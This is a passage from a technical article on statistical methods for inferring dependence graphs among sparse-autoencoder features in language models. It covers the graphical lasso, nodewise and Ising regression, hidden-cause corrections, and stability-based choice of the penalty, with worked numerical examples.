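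Every true edge must also be strong enough to stand out from sampling noise, with a strength of at least some multiple of √(log p / n). Brain recordings fall well short of this requirement. Vinci, Ventura and colleagues (2018) report in *Adjusted regularization of cortical covariance* that the partial correlations between cortical neurons are neither large nor sparse. They simulated a network of 49 neurons with realistic settings and 118 true edges out of 1,176 possible ones. From 200 samples, the graphical lasso with a cross-validated penalty returned 642 edges. They got better results by lowering the penalty for pairs of neurons that sit close together or respond to similar stimuli. SAE features have no physical position, so at least the adjustment for distance doesn't carry over.

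The last condition, irrepresentability, roughly requires that a unit's true neighbours not predict any non-neighbour too well. For nodewise regression, the test is to regress each non-neighbour on the unit's true neighbours and add up the coefficients, flipping the sign of any whose neighbour has a negative link to the unit. The total must stay between −1 and 1. Meinshausen and Bühlmann proved that if it falls outside that range, selecting a false neighbour becomes almost certain as the amount of data grows.

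Four units are enough to break it. Let units 2 and 3 be independent, and let units 1 and 4 each equal 0.6 times unit 2 plus 0.6 times unit 3 plus independent noise. Units 1 and 4 then have no direct link, but the coefficients for predicting unit 4 add up to 1.2. In the regression for unit 1, the two true neighbours get 0.6 − λ each. Units 1 and 4 correlate at 0.72, so the covariance left for unit 4 is

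0.72 − 2 × 0.6 × (0.6 − λ) = 1.2λ,

which is above λ whatever λ is. The false edge therefore appears at every penalty that keeps the true ones. Raising λ past 0.6 removes the true neighbours and still leaves the false one. The AND rule doesn't help either, because unit 4 selects unit 1 for the same reason.

Ravikumar and colleagues use this pattern to compare the two estimators. With ρ in place of 0.6, the nodewise condition holds up to ρ = 0.5, while their condition for the graphical lasso holds only up to about 0.21. They cite an earlier proof by Meinshausen that the graphical lasso fails above about 0.22 however large the sample is. For one hub joined to three other units, the nodewise condition holds at any correlation below 1, while the graphical lasso condition holds only up to 0.41. They did not know whether nodewise regression always has the weaker condition, but these cases favour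 it for strongly correlated units.

Two features that both respond to the same pair of simpler features would form this pattern, and a large dictionary could easily contain many such cases. Nobody can check the irrepresentability condition directly, because it depends on the true graph and covariance matrix. Wang and Allen show that deleting weak edges after estimation removes the need for this condition. They instead require that the eigenvalues of the covariance matrix be neither too close to zero nor too large, and they raise the minimum strength required of true edges by a factor that grows with the square root of the total number of edges.

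### Near-duplicate features

Near-duplicate units produce an eigenvalue close to zero, so they violate the weaker condition too. In the earlier example, two copies of unit 2 with noise of variance 0.1 reduced unit 1's partial correlation with either copy from 0.51 to 0.15. With noise of variance 0.01, the copies correlate at 0.99 and the partial correlation falls to 0.05. An estimator could easily miss an edge this weak in a large graph, even though the edge is real.

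The lasso also has no unique solution when two columns are identical, because any way of splitting a coefficient between them gives the same fit and the same penalty. Coordinate descent starting from zero assigns the whole coefficient to whichever of the two comes first in the column order. After that update, the second column's covariance with the residual is exactly λ, so its coefficient stays at zero.

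If the twins differ slightly, the solution is unique but depends heavily on sampling noise. Suppose they correlate at 0.99 with each other and at about 0.6 with unit 1. With λ = 0.1, the regression for unit 1 drops the weaker twin once their correlations with unit 1 differ by 0.005. For Gaussian data with 1,000 independent samples, chance alone produces a gap large enough to drop one twin about one time in six, or about two times in three if the twins correlate at 0.999. The regression may well keep the other twin on a second sample of tokens, so an edge can look unstable even though the underlying relationship is stable.

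The AND rule can miss the link. The regression for either twin selects the other with a coefficient of 0.89, which leaves 0.6 − 0.6 × 0.89 = 0.066 for unit 1. This is below λ, so neither twin's regression selects unit 1, and the AND rule gives unit 1 no edge to either twin. This also happens when the twins correlate at only 0.96, the lowest correlation between neighbouring-layer copies of the panic feature in GPT-2. The OR rule keeps at least one edge. The graphical lasso gives unit 1 an edge of about 0.14 to each twin, which avoids the arbitrary choice but makes one strong relationship look like two weak ones.

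The obvious remedy is to find groups of nearly identical columns before fitting and replace each group with its average. In the example, this brings the partial correlation back to about 0.51. But averaging discards any differences between the columns in a group, and the graph also depends on the cut-off for "nearly identical". Without a step like this, a missing edge between two SAE features is weak evidence that they are unrelated, because a third feature may be a copy of one of them.

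### Dictionaries wider than the activation vector

The unpenalised inverse fails for two separate reasons. One is having fewer samples than units, as Cavallo, Rey and colleagues (2026) note in *Joint Precision Neural Networks*. Using more tokens can fix this problem, at least for features that fire often enough.

The other reason is that the features contain redundant information, which more tokens cannot fix. An SAE for the smallest GPT-2 model reads activation vectors of 768 numbers. Before the function σ sets most entries to zero, each feature is a weighted sum of those 768 numbers plus a constant. The covariance matrix of 131,072 such sums has rank at most 768, so it has no inverse at any sample size.

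For example, four features could be u, v, u + v and u − v, where u and v are independent numbers. The first feature equals the third minus the second, the fourth plus the second, and half the sum of the third and fourth. Each formula predicts it perfectly but gives it a different set of neighbours, so the data don't determine which set to use. A lasso with a small penalty will select the third and fourth features, since that formula has the smallest coefficients. The penalty therefore determines which of several equally accurate graphs comes out, as well as removing noise.

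The function σ breaks the exact linear relations, so the covariance matrix of the final activations can have a rank above 768. But features that tend to be active on the same tokens still behave much like weighted sums of the same few numbers, so they are approximately redundant. Meinshausen and Bühlmann rule out this redundancy by assuming that every unit has some variance the others cannot explain, though they allow far more units than samples. They add that when the true covariance matrix has no inverse, the distribution doesn't uniquely define the edges.

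### From 768 neurons to 131,072 features

Graphs of a few hundred neurons are easy to compute. A dictionary of 131,072 features, the size in a study that comes up later, is a different matter. The graphical lasso figures below assume one second for 768 units, and the nodewise row assumes 100,000 samples and 50 steps per regression:

| | 768 neurons | 131,072 features |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Possible edges | 294,528 | 8.6 billion |
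| One covariance matrix (4-byte numbers) | 2.4 MB | 69 GB |
| Graphical lasso, time growing as p³ | 1 second | 58 days |
| Graphical lasso, time growing as p⁴ | 1 second | 27 years |
| Nodewise regression, operations | 2.9 trillion | 86 quadrillion |

The growth rates come from *Exact Covariance Thresholding into Connected Components for large-scale Graphical Lasso* (Mazumder and Hastie, 2011), which puts most solvers between p³ and p⁴. The graphical lasso must also hold several matrices of this size in memory. A processor doing ten trillion operations a second would need about two and a half hours for the nodewise regressions, which can also be split across many machines because they are independent of each other.

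The covariance matrix itself takes little computation when activations are sparse. If 64 features are active at a token, that token contributes at most 4,096 nonzero products, while the full matrix has 17 billion entries. The means can be subtracted at the end.

The same paper by Mazumder and Hastie gives an exact shortcut for the graphical lasso. The shortcut joins every pair of units whose sample covariance is above λ in absolute value, then splits the result into connected components, which are groups with no joins between them. The graphical lasso solution has exactly the same components, so each can be solved as a separate, smaller problem. This holds because the fitted covariances between components can all be zero if the sample covariances there are within λ of zero, which the thresholding guarantees. The edges inside a component can still differ. In the chain at λ = 0.3, thresholding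 joins all three pairs, while the graphical lasso keeps two.

On data for 2,000 genes, ten fits with small components took 0.02 seconds in total with the split and 3,866 seconds without it. When the largest component averaged 727 genes, the times were 413 and 13,214 seconds. The split also made it feasible to fit 24,481 genes, at about 15 seconds per fit, but only at penalties that kept the largest component to around 460 genes. *Scalable Computation of Regularized Precision Matrices via Stochastic Optimization* (2015) notes that a closely related rule is also useful only if the largest component is small compared with p.

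That condition is hard to meet with a big dictionary. In a random graph, a giant component starts to form when the number of joins passes half the number of nodes. For 131,072 features, this is about 65,000 joins out of 8.6 billion pairs, or 0.0008%. Real correlations cluster, so the giant component forms somewhat later, but the shortcut will probably help only with extremely sparse graphs.

A more flexible approach is to screen candidates by keeping only the 500 features that correlate most strongly with each feature and running its nodewise regression on those. Storing the candidates takes about half a gigabyte, and each regression becomes small. However, screening can miss direct links between units that are uncorrelated. In the four-unit example, units 2 and 3 have no correlation but a partial correlation of −0.72, so screening would discard the strongest link in that graph first. Near-duplicates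 also cause trouble here, because hundreds of them can fill a feature's list and exclude a neighbour that carries different information.

We can detect these losses by fitting a regression on the candidates, then computing the covariance between its residual and every feature that the screening left out. We add any feature whose covariance exceeds λ in absolute value and fit again. Once no such feature remains, the result also solves the full lasso, by the optimality conditions that Meinshausen and Bühlmann use in their proofs. For unit 2 with only units 1 and 4 as candidates and λ = 0.1, the residual has a covariance of −0.35 with unit 3, so we add unit 3 back. The check takes one pass over the dictionary per feature. It recovers only what the full lasso would have found, so it still misses edges hidden by a near-duplicate.

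## Handling features that are mostly zero and causes that are not measured

The Gaussian estimators use covariance, which is a poor measure of dependence between features that are zero on almost every token. It fails to reveal pairs of features that tend not to be active on the same token, and it can produce edges between features that are conditionally independent. The estimators also assume that every common cause is one of the nodes, which is rarely true of a neural network.

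### What correlation misses

Take two features that each fire on 10% of tokens. If they were independent, both would fire on 1% of tokens. This table compares that case with three others, treating each feature as simply on or off:

| Both fire on | Correlation | Log odds ratio |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 5% of tokens | 0.44 | 2.83 |
| 1% of tokens | 0 | 0 |
| 0.1% of tokens | −0.10 | −2.50 |
| no tokens | −0.11 | −∞ |

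The log odds ratio is log(p₁₁p₀₀ / p₁₀p₀₁), where p₁₁ is the share of tokens on which both features fire, p₀₀ is the share on which neither fires, and p₁₀ and p₀₁ are the shares on which only one fires. In the first row it is log(0.05 × 0.85 / 0.05²) = log 17. The log odds ratio is zero for independent features and has no limit in either direction. By this measure, the first and third pairs are about equally dependent, with opposite signs. The third pair looks almost unrelated by correlation because its correlation cannot fall below −0.11, even if the features never fire together.

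The lowest possible correlation between two features that both fire at rate q is −q/(1 − q). Suppose an SAE has one feature for each day of the week, each feature fires on 0.1% of tokens, and no two fire on the same token. Every pair then correlates at only −0.001, so a correlation graph would almost certainly show the seven features as unrelated.

Linear methods also create false edges. Suppose features A and B fire independently, each on 10% of tokens. Feature C fires on half the tokens where A and B both fire and nowhere else. Feature D does the same, independently of C. Once we know A and B, C gives no further information about D, so the graph should have no edge between them. Yet their partial correlation given A and B is 0.45, because a linear prediction can only add separate contributions from A and B, while C and D depend on both firing together. The prediction misses the effect of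 that combination on both C and D, which leaves them correlated. Balcells and colleagues thought they saw this AND pattern in GPT-2, so it may well occur in real graphs.

### The Ising model for on/off codes

The Ising model, which comes from the physics of magnets, does for binary data what the precision matrix does for Gaussian data. Write sᵢ = +1 if feature i fires and −1 if it doesn't. The probability of a whole pattern of firing is

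p(s) = (1/Z) exp( Σᵢ<ⱼ Jᵢⱼ sᵢ sⱼ + Σᵢ hᵢ sᵢ ).

The coupling Jᵢⱼ is positive if features i and j tend to fire together once the other features are accounted for, and negative if they tend to exclude each other. The field hᵢ makes feature i more or less likely to fire overall. With only two features, the log odds ratio equals 4J, so the couplings in the first and third rows of the table are 0.71 and −0.63. The fields in those rows are −0.71 and −1.67, although all the features fire on 10% of tokens, so a feature's field depends on more than its firing rate.

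A coupling of zero means that two features are conditionally independent, provided that the pairwise model is right and every firing pattern is possible. An SAE that keeps exactly k features at each token violates the second condition, because most patterns can never occur. The fixed-k constraint that made the covariance matrix non-invertible is therefore a problem for the Ising model too, though dropping many live features should also loosen it here.

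Fitting the model directly is impractical because Z is a sum over all 2ᵖ patterns, which is already a billion terms for 30 features. Ravikumar, Wainwright and Lafferty (2010), in *High-dimensional Ising model selection using ℓ1-regularized logistic regression*, avoid Z by predicting one unit at a time from the others. With fields included, the model implies

P(sᵣ = 1 | rest) = 1 / (1 + exp(−2(hᵣ + Σₜ Jᵣₜ sₜ))),

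which is an ordinary logistic regression. For each unit, we minimise the average of −log P(sᵣ | rest) plus λ Σₜ |Jᵣₜ|, and the units with nonzero couplings are its neighbours. An AND or OR rule then combines the regressions, as in the nodewise lasso. In the example above, this regression can predict C with large couplings to A and B and none to D, so the false edge disappears. (A penalty that shrinks the two large couplings may bring some of it back.)

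Ravikumar and colleagues proved that the method finds the right graph with high probability from on the order of d³ log p samples, where d is the largest number of neighbours. They tested it on grids and on stars, where one hub connects to every other unit, with 64, 100 and 225 units. The success rates for different sizes lined up once they divided the number of samples by d log p, so the cubic factor is probably an artefact of the proof. On 64-unit stars, which they consider among the hardest cases for their method, it was competitive with a tree-fitting algorithm that knew the true number of edges.

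These results transfer poorly to SAE features. The model in the proof has couplings but no fields, so every unit fires half the time. The conditions resemble those for the nodewise lasso, except that they weight each sample by 4P(1 − P), where P is the probability that the unit fires given the others. A sample has weight 1 at P = 0.5 but only 0.004 at P = 0.001, so most tokens provide little information about a rare feature.

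The penalty also brings back part of the original problem. With two features and a fitted field, the coupling is nonzero only if the covariance of the two ±1 columns exceeds λ in absolute value. This covariance is 0.16 for the pair that often fires together and −0.036 for the pair that rarely does. Any λ between 0.036 and 0.16 therefore keeps the first pair and drops the second, although their log odds ratios are nearly the same size. If two features each fire on 1% of tokens and never together, λ must be below 0.0004 to keep the pair. Scaling the columns and choosing λ separately for each regression helps with differences in firing rate, but doesn't remove the gap between positive and negative pairs with the same rate.

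No choice of model makes up for a sample too small to be expected to contain many joint firings. Two independent features that each fire on 0.1% of tokens should fire together about ten times in 10 million tokens, so finding no joint firings would be good evidence that the features exclude each other. In 1 million tokens we expect only one, so finding none would be very weak evidence.

### Rank-based copulas and zero-inflated models

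Turning activations into on/off codes discards how strongly each feature fires. One family of methods keeps the Gaussian graph but doesn't require each column to have a Gaussian distribution. Liu, Lafferty and Wasserman (2009), in *The Nonparanormal*, assume that smoothly transforming each variable would make the variables jointly Gaussian. *High Dimensional Semiparametric Gaussian Copula Graphical Models* (2012) uses ranks, which no increasing transformation can change, so it doesn't need to estimate the transformations. The paper recommends this as a safe replacement for the Gaussian model even when the data are Gaussian.

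One such rank measure is Kendall's τ. It takes every pair of samples and scores +1 if the two units change in the same direction, −1 if they change in opposite directions and 0 if either is tied. The average score is τ. *Local and Global Inference for High Dimensional Nonparanormal Graphical Models* (2015) gives the underlying correlation as sin(πτ/2). The matrix of these correlations replaces the usual correlation matrix in the graphical lasso.

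Ties make this method unsuitable for SAE features. If a feature fires on 10% of tokens, it is zero at both tokens in 81% of token pairs. Even a feature and its exact copy then have a τ of only 0.19, and the formula gives them a correlation of 0.29. Corrections for ties exist, but the method's assumption still fails, because no smooth transformation can turn a column that is 90% zeros into a Gaussian one. The method is much better suited to graphs of raw neurons, whose activations in most language models are rarely exactly equal.

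Measurements of gene activity in single cells are a closer equivalent of SAE data, because they are zero for many genes that look active when averaged over a population of cells. *Graphical Models for Zero-Inflated Single Cell Gene Expression* (2016) handles this with a hurdle model, which models whether a value is nonzero separately from how large it is. Two genes share an edge if their on/off states are linked, if their strengths are linked, or if the on/off state of one is linked to the strength of the other. In simulations the method was more sensitive than existing ones, even when the data did not quite follow the model. The main drawback for a dictionary is that each of the millions of feature pairs needs several parameters instead of one.

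Zeros can also help determine the direction of edges. Gaussian data could not distinguish the three causal arrangements of the chain, but *Directed Graphical Models and Causal Discovery for Zero-Inflated Data* (Yu, Drton and Shojaie, 2020) shows that data from a directed hurdle model identify the exact directed graph under a fairly weak assumption. This doesn't help within one layer, where features don't directly influence each other, but it could help with graphs across layers.

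### Using an Ising model to find concept manifolds

*Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?* is the most detailed application of the Ising model to SAE features so far. A concept manifold is the curved, low-dimensional shape that activations trace as a concept varies. In layer 19 of the language model Llama-3.1-8B, the days of the week form a circle, temperatures a line, and years a helix. The aim is to find which features jointly represent a manifold, without knowing in advance which manifolds exist.

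The signs of the couplings show which of the two representations described earlier the SAE uses for a concept. The couplings are positive in a small group of features that all fire together (capture) and negative among features that each cover a separate part of the shape (tiling), such as the seven features for days of the week. The paper also describes a form of tiling called dilution, in which many redundant features overlap and the couplings have mixed signs. It distinguishes the three cases by the average sign of the couplings in a group, which is near +1 for capture, near −1 for clean tiling and near 0 for dilution. A captured group should also have about as many features as the shape has dimensions, while a tiled or diluted group has many more.

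The fitting procedure has four steps:

1. Convert each activation to +1 or −1.
2. Fit all the couplings at once by maximising the pseudo-likelihood, which is the product of the conditional probabilities from the logistic regressions. J has to be symmetric during the fit, so there is no need for an AND or OR rule. A score called the extended BIC, which charges for every edge, sets the penalty.
3. Split the graph into communities with the Louvain algorithm, using the size of each coupling and ignoring its sign. A group of mutually exclusive features can then form a community just as a group that fires together can.
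4. Check that a few principal components explain most of the variation within each community, as they should if its features describe one low-dimensional shape.

The first test used synthetic data with known answers. The researchers built 48 shapes (six versions each of circles, spheres, tori, Möbius strips, Swiss rolls, helices, disks and line segments) and placed each in its own random subspace of a 128-dimensional space. Each sample was the sum of points from four randomly chosen shapes plus a tiny bit of noise. They trained SAEs with 512 features on 2 million such samples, allowing between 3 and 25 active features. The couplings formed blocks that matched the true shapes, most cleanly with about 8 to 16 active features. The blocks were weak when fewer features were active, because the SAE shared features between shapes, and they broke into fragments when more were active.

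The shapes in each sample were chosen at random, so this result shows that the method can work when concepts do not tend to appear together. In real text they do, and much of the problem is telling features of one concept from features of two related concepts. The SAE settings also matter. Compact capture was best with about four active features, but the graph was clearest with more, so the best dictionary for one purpose may not be the best for the other.

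For the language model, the researchers trained SAEs on 500 million tokens of The Pile, a large text collection. They ran the procedure on an SAE with 32,768 features, an average of 64 of them active per token, which gives about 537 million possible couplings. Three concepts they had already studied with labelled prompts (temperature, colour and political bias) formed separate communities. The procedure also found a group they had not been looking for, whose features track uncertainty and measurement error in scientific writing.

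They also compared five ways of scoring pairs. For colours, days and temperature, they used labelled data to pick the three best features for each concept, then checked whether each score was high within a concept and low between concepts. The Ising couplings and conditional co-activation (how often one feature fires given that another does) separated the concepts most clearly. Decoder cosine similarity and Pearson correlation failed to separate them. This is useful evidence against the two most common baselines, but it doesn't show that the Ising model is worth the extra computation, because conditional co-activation only requires counting. The comparison is also small, since nine features make 36 pairs and only nine of those are within a concept, and they judged the results by looking at heat maps.

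Recovering three known concepts is little evidence of how many of the other communities are spurious. There is reason to expect that some are, because every SAE on the language model needed many more features than a shape had dimensions. This puts the SAEs in the diluted regime, where, according to the paper, communities should be poorly defined. The paper describes the whole procedure as a workaround until better dictionaries exist.

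### One hidden cause links all its effects

The paper introduces the Ising model partly to remove indirect correlations, but a graph can only account for variables that it contains. Suppose a hidden cause with variance 1 drives several units, each equal to 0.6 times the cause plus independent noise, and the units have no other connection. Every pair correlates at 0.36. With the cause in the graph, there would be one edge from it to each unit. Without it, every pair of units gets an edge:

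| Units driven by the cause | False edges | Partial correlation of each pair |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 3 | 3 | 0.26 |
| 10 | 45 | 0.093 |
| 100 | 4,950 | 0.010 |

False edges between units that share a hidden cause weaken as the number of those units grows, because controlling for the other units almost controls for the cause itself. A hidden cause that affects few units therefore produces the strongest false edges, while one that affects many units produces many weak ones.

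In language models, topic is a clear example of an unmeasured cause. Suppose a topic covers 10% of tokens, and two features each fire independently on 10% of the tokens within it and never outside it. Their correlation is only 0.09, but their log odds ratio is 2.49, close to the 2.83 of the strongly related pair in the first table. The log odds ratio makes it easier to see when features exclude each other, but it also makes a shared topic look like a strong direct link. As in the Gaussian case, the coupling weakens if the graph contains many other features of the same topic.

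The SAE's error is another hidden cause. The dictionary in the manifold study explained 86% of the variance in the activations, so any concept in the remaining 14% can link the features it influences. Features in earlier layers can also be hidden causes, since two features may respond to the same earlier feature that is not a node in the graph.

The network computes every feature in a layer from the preceding text by a fixed function, and features in the same layer do not act on each other. If we could condition on everything upstream, no dependence would be left and the graph would be empty. Every edge within a layer therefore comes from common causes, and the features of a concept manifold are connected because they reflect one underlying quantity. We therefore have to choose which common causes to remove. For example, someone looking for features that describe temperature wants to remove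 the effect of the topic "weather reports" but keep the effect of temperature.

### Separating broad causes from narrow links

Chandrasekaran, Parrilo and Willsky (2012), in *Latent variable graphical model selection via convex optimization*, in effect sort causes by how widely they act. For jointly Gaussian variables, the precision matrix of the observed units is

Θ = K − L.

K is the precision matrix that the observed units would have if the hidden variables were known, and it is sparse if there are few direct links. L contains the effect of the hidden variables. Its rank (the number of independent patterns needed to build it) is at most the number of hidden variables. In the example with ten units, every off-diagonal entry of K is zero and every entry of L is 0.13, so L has rank 1.

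The estimator looks for both parts at once. With S as the sample covariance matrix, it minimises

−log det(K − L) + tr(S(K − L)) + λ(γ Σ |kᵢⱼ| + tr L),

where K − L must be positive definite and L can have no negative eigenvalues. The first two terms and the penalty on K work as in the graphical lasso. The trace of L is the sum of its eigenvalues, so penalising it sets small eigenvalues to zero and keeps the number of hidden causes low. The constant γ sets the balance between explaining dependence by edges and explaining it by hidden causes.

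This split is not always possible. A published comment on the paper, *Discussion* (2012), points out that a matrix can be both sparse and low-rank. For example, a hidden cause that affects only two units looks exactly like a direct link between them. Chandrasekaran and colleagues therefore assume that each unit has few direct links and that the hidden causes are spread over many units. They also need a condition similar to irrepresentability, hidden effects strong enough to detect, and at least about as many independent samples as units. The last requirement is hard to meet in genetics but fairly easy for language models, where tokens are plentiful.

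In simulations with 36 observed units and one to three hidden ones, the estimator recovered both the direct links and the number of hidden causes, given enough samples. However, each hidden cause affected 80% of the units. A topic might affect a few hundred features in a dictionary of 16,384, or about 2%, and a large corpus has many topics. It is therefore not safe to assume that features have few hidden causes or that each cause affects most features.

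They also fitted monthly returns for 84 large American companies from 1990 to 2007. The ordinary graphical lasso gave 646 edges. With five hidden variables, the new estimator gave 135 and matched the sample covariance better, with a divergence of 17.7 instead of 44.4. The strongest remaining links included AT&T with Verizon and Merrill Lynch with Morgan Stanley, as one would hope after removing market-wide movements. But the divergence was measured on the data used to fit each model, so it doesn't show that the smaller graph would predict new returns better. A second comment, also titled *Discussion* (2012), raises the question of whether the method would do nearly as well as the graphical lasso if there were no hidden variables. This is a reasonable concern when it isn't known whether any exist.

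### Deleting the weak edges instead

Wang and Allen use their thresholded graphical lasso, which removed the false edge from the chain earlier, as a much simpler remedy for hidden causes. They argue that edges due to hidden variables are usually weaker than direct ones, so a cut-off can remove them. In the table above, the false edges are around 0.01 when the hidden cause drives 100 units, which makes them easy to separate from a direct link of 0.5. With three units they are 0.26, and a cut-off high enough to remove them would also remove many real links.

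Their proof doesn't require L to have low rank, but the hidden variables must change each entry of the covariance matrix by at most a constant multiple of √(log p / n). For 16,384 features and 10 million independent tokens, the square root is about 0.001. The hidden cause in the example changes each covariance by 0.36, however many units it drives. Using more tokens widens the gap, because it lowers the limit without reducing the hidden cause's effect. The proof therefore gives little assurance for language models, although the cut-off may still work well when hidden causes are broad.

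In most of the simulations, thresholding recovered the direct links better than the method of Chandrasekaran and colleagues. The basic setting had 30 observed and 20 hidden units, which puts an estimator that assumes few hidden causes at a disadvantage. In the main comparisons, every method was also given the true number of edges, which is unknown for a real network. Thresholding still did better when the settings were chosen from the data using the extended BIC.

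Wang and Allen then applied all three methods to recordings of 227 neurons in the visual cortex of a mouse that was watching moving stripes. Without a wiring diagram, they checked how many edges joined neurons that preferred the same one of eight directions:

| Method | Edges between neurons with the same preference |
| --- | --- |
| Graphical lasso | 18% |
| Sparse plus low-rank | 29% |
| Thresholded graphical lasso | 32% |

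They read this as support for thresholding, but the thresholded graph was also the sparsest, and keeping only the strongest edges would probably raise the score whether or not it dealt with hidden causes. The measure is also questionable, because two neurons with the same preferred direction respond to the same stripes. A method that removed the effect of the stimulus perfectly might therefore lose many of these edges and score worse.

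Both methods assume Gaussian data, so they account for unmeasured causes but not for SAE features being mostly zero. Chandrasekaran and colleagues leave non-Gaussian variables as an open question, while Wang and Allen suggest that thresholding would extend easily to Ising models. For an SAE dictionary, that would mean fitting the logistic regressions with a small penalty and deleting the weak couplings. If a hidden cause can be measured, it is safer to include it in the regressions, because there is then no need to assume that its effects are weak or widely spread. For example, a topic label for each document and the main directions of the SAE's error can be added to every regression as unpenalised predictors.

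## Choosing the penalty by stability

The penalty λ largely determines how many edges a graph has, and neither the graphical lasso nor nodewise regression comes with a rule for setting it. With 10,000 independent Gaussian samples of 16,384 independent units, a penalty of 0.05 would give about 77 edges and a penalty of 0.04 would give about 8,500, all of them false. Raising λ removes false edges but also weak real ones, and nobody knows in advance how strong the real ones are.

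A common way to choose the penalty without a reference graph is to estimate the graph repeatedly from different parts of the data and pick a penalty at which the estimates agree.

### How StARS works

Liu, Roeder and Wasserman (2010), in *Stability Approach to Regularization Selection (StARS) for High Dimensional Graphical Models*, look for the smallest penalty at which the graph still replicates across subsamples:

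1. Draw N subsamples without replacement, each containing 10√n of the n samples.
2. Estimate a graph from every subsample at every λ on a grid.
3. For each pair of nodes, compute θ, the share of these graphs that contain the edge.
4. Compute the pair's instability, 2θ(1 − θ), which is the chance that two of the graphs disagree about the edge. It is zero if all the graphs agree and 0.5 if they split evenly.
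5. Average the instability over all p(p − 1)/2 pairs.
6. Make the average monotone by replacing its value at each λ with the largest value at that λ or any larger one.
7. Choose the smallest λ whose value is at most 0.05.

(The paper works with 1/λ, so it looks for the largest value instead of the smallest.)

Step 6 is needed because very dense graphs also look stable. *Multi-omics network reconstruction with collaborative graphical lasso*, a 2024 paper that extends StARS to three tuning parameters, explains that the same edges keep appearing once the graphs are dense enough. If λ is so small that the graph from every subsample connects every pair of nodes, the instability is zero, and without step 6 StARS would choose the complete graph.

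For example, take five nodes, which form ten pairs, and 20 subsamples. At some λ, all 20 graphs agree about eight of the pairs. One of the other two edges appears in 10 graphs (θ = 0.5) and the other in 18 (θ = 0.9). Their instabilities are 0.5 and 0.18, so the average over ten pairs is 0.068, and StARS rejects this penalty. At a larger λ, the two edges appear in 2 and 19 graphs (θ = 0.1 and 0.95). The average is then (0.18 + 0.095)/10 = 0.0275, which is low enough to accept. (An edge can appear more often at a larger penalty if a competing edge drops out.)

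### What StARS guarantees and how it compares

Liu and colleagues prove that, as the number of samples grows, the chosen graph contains every true edge with probability approaching 1. The proof doesn't limit the number of false edges. This was deliberate, because they had gene networks in mind, where later experiments can remove false edges but are unlikely to recover a missing one. The same reasoning applies to a graph that only supplies candidates for circuit analysis.

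The proof also assumes much of what we want to know. It requires that some penalty gives low instability, and that the estimator finds all the true edges from a subsample at that penalty and every smaller one. The proof's constants are too large to be useful in practice. For 16,384 features, 20 penalties and ten million independent samples, the bound on the error in the average instability is 1.6 at 95% confidence, although the instability can never exceed 0.5. The real error is probably far smaller.

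The simulations are more informative. Liu and colleagues compared StARS with three standard methods. Cross-validation picks the penalty whose fitted model best matches held-out samples. The Akaike and Bayesian information criteria (AIC and BIC) reward fit and charge for each parameter, 2 for AIC and log n for BIC. In a neighbourhood graph, nodes that lie close together on a square tend to be linked, and in a hub graph, each group of 20 nodes has one hub linked to the other 19. The table gives the F1 score, which combines the share of estimated edges that are true (precision) with the share of true edges found (recall):

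| | Neighbourhood, 40 nodes, n = 800 | Hub, 40 nodes, n = 800 | Neighbourhood, 100 nodes, n = 400 | Hub, 100 nodes, n = 400 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Best possible λ | 0.91 | 0.99 | 0.77 | 0.95 |
| StARS | 0.82 | 0.61 | 0.74 | 0.63 |
| BIC | 0.98 | 0.65 | 0.29 | 0.35 |
| AIC | 0.92 | 0.40 | 0.23 | 0.29 |
| Cross-validation | 0.24 | 0.38 | 0.24 | 0.27 |

BIC was best with 40 nodes, and StARS was clearly best with 100. On the larger graphs, the other three methods found every true edge, but roughly 80% or more of the edges they found were false. Even StARS had a precision of only 0.46 on the larger hub graph. The first two rows use graphs from a single subsample, while the others use all the data, which is why BIC could beat the "best possible" λ in the first column.

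BIC may also have been at a disadvantage because the paper's formula scores the graphical lasso's own estimate, in which the penalty has shrunk the edge weights. A smaller penalty shrinks them less and improves the fit, so BIC may favor a graph with extra edges just because its weights are less shrunken. Refitting each graph without a penalty before scoring it avoids this problem.

Later evidence is less favourable to StARS. *An integrated method for clustering and association network inference* (2025) found that a version of StARS did much worse than the information criteria when edges had to appear in 90% of subsamples. At 60% to 80% it did about as well but took much more computation, so the paper recommends the information criteria. The networks tested connected only 3 to 10 clusters of variables, so the result may not hold for large graphs.

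Even an ideal choice of λ may not be good enough. Bu (2019), in *Brain Connectivity Networks in Theory and Practice*, simulated graphs with 116 nodes and 115 edges and tuned each method using the true graph. Counting both missing and false edges, these were the average numbers of errors:

| | 200 samples | 1,000 samples |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Nodewise regression, AND rule | 76 | 27 |
| Nodewise regression, OR rule | 99 | 90 |
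| Graphical lasso | 77 | 32 |
| Thresholded partial correlations | 112 | 29 |

An empty graph would make 115 errors. No rule for choosing a single λ could have beaten these figures on average, because Bu picked the value with the fewest errors. The AND rule did far better than the OR rule here, although the simulated graphs probably contained hubs, whose edges the AND rule can lose.

### Large sparse graphs pass the cut-off automatically

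StARS averages instability over all pairs of features. In a sparse graph, the vast majority of pairs have no edge in any subsample. These pairs have zero instability, so they keep the average low however unstable the actual edges are.

We can work out how sparse is sparse enough. Let d be the mean of θ over all pairs, which is also the average edge density of the subsample graphs. The curve 2θ(1 − θ) bends downwards, so its average can't be larger than its value at the average θ:

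average instability ≤ 2d(1 − d).

The right-hand side is at most 0.05 whenever d is at most (1 − √0.9)/2, or about 2.57%, so any family of graphs below that density passes. Suppose every subsample gave a completely random graph with 2.5% of pairs joined. Two such graphs would share only 2.5% of their edges, but StARS would accept them because the average instability would be 2 × 0.025 × 0.975 ≈ 0.049.

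This also means that StARS cannot settle on a sparser graph. It takes the smallest λ that passes, so with a fine enough grid it keeps lowering λ until the subsample graphs reach at least 2.57% density:

| Nodes | Minimum neighbours per node | Minimum edges |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 40 | 1.0 | 20 |
| 100 | 2.5 | 127 |
| 768 | 20 | 7,557 |
| 16,384 | 420 | 3.4 million |
| 131,072 | 3,363 | 220 million |

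The minimum is reasonable for 40 or 100 nodes, though it already limits precision a little. The 100-node hub graph had 95 true edges, so an estimate with at least 127 edges could not have precision above about 75%. For a large dictionary, the minimum is far too high. If each of 131,072 features had 10 neighbours, at least 99.7% of the edges in the subsample graphs would be false.

The final graph may be much sparser than this, because researchers usually refit it to all the data at the chosen λ. The full data have less sampling noise, so fewer false edges exceed the penalty. In *Generalized Stability Approach for Regularized Graphical Models* (Müller, Bonneau and Kurtz, 2016), with 4,000 nodes and λ = 0.08, a fit to all 2,000 samples joined 0.03% of the pairs that had no true edge. A fit to a subsample of 447 joined 6.8% of them and also found fewer of the true edges. If the two graphs differ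 this much, we learn little about the reported graph from the stability of the subsample graphs.

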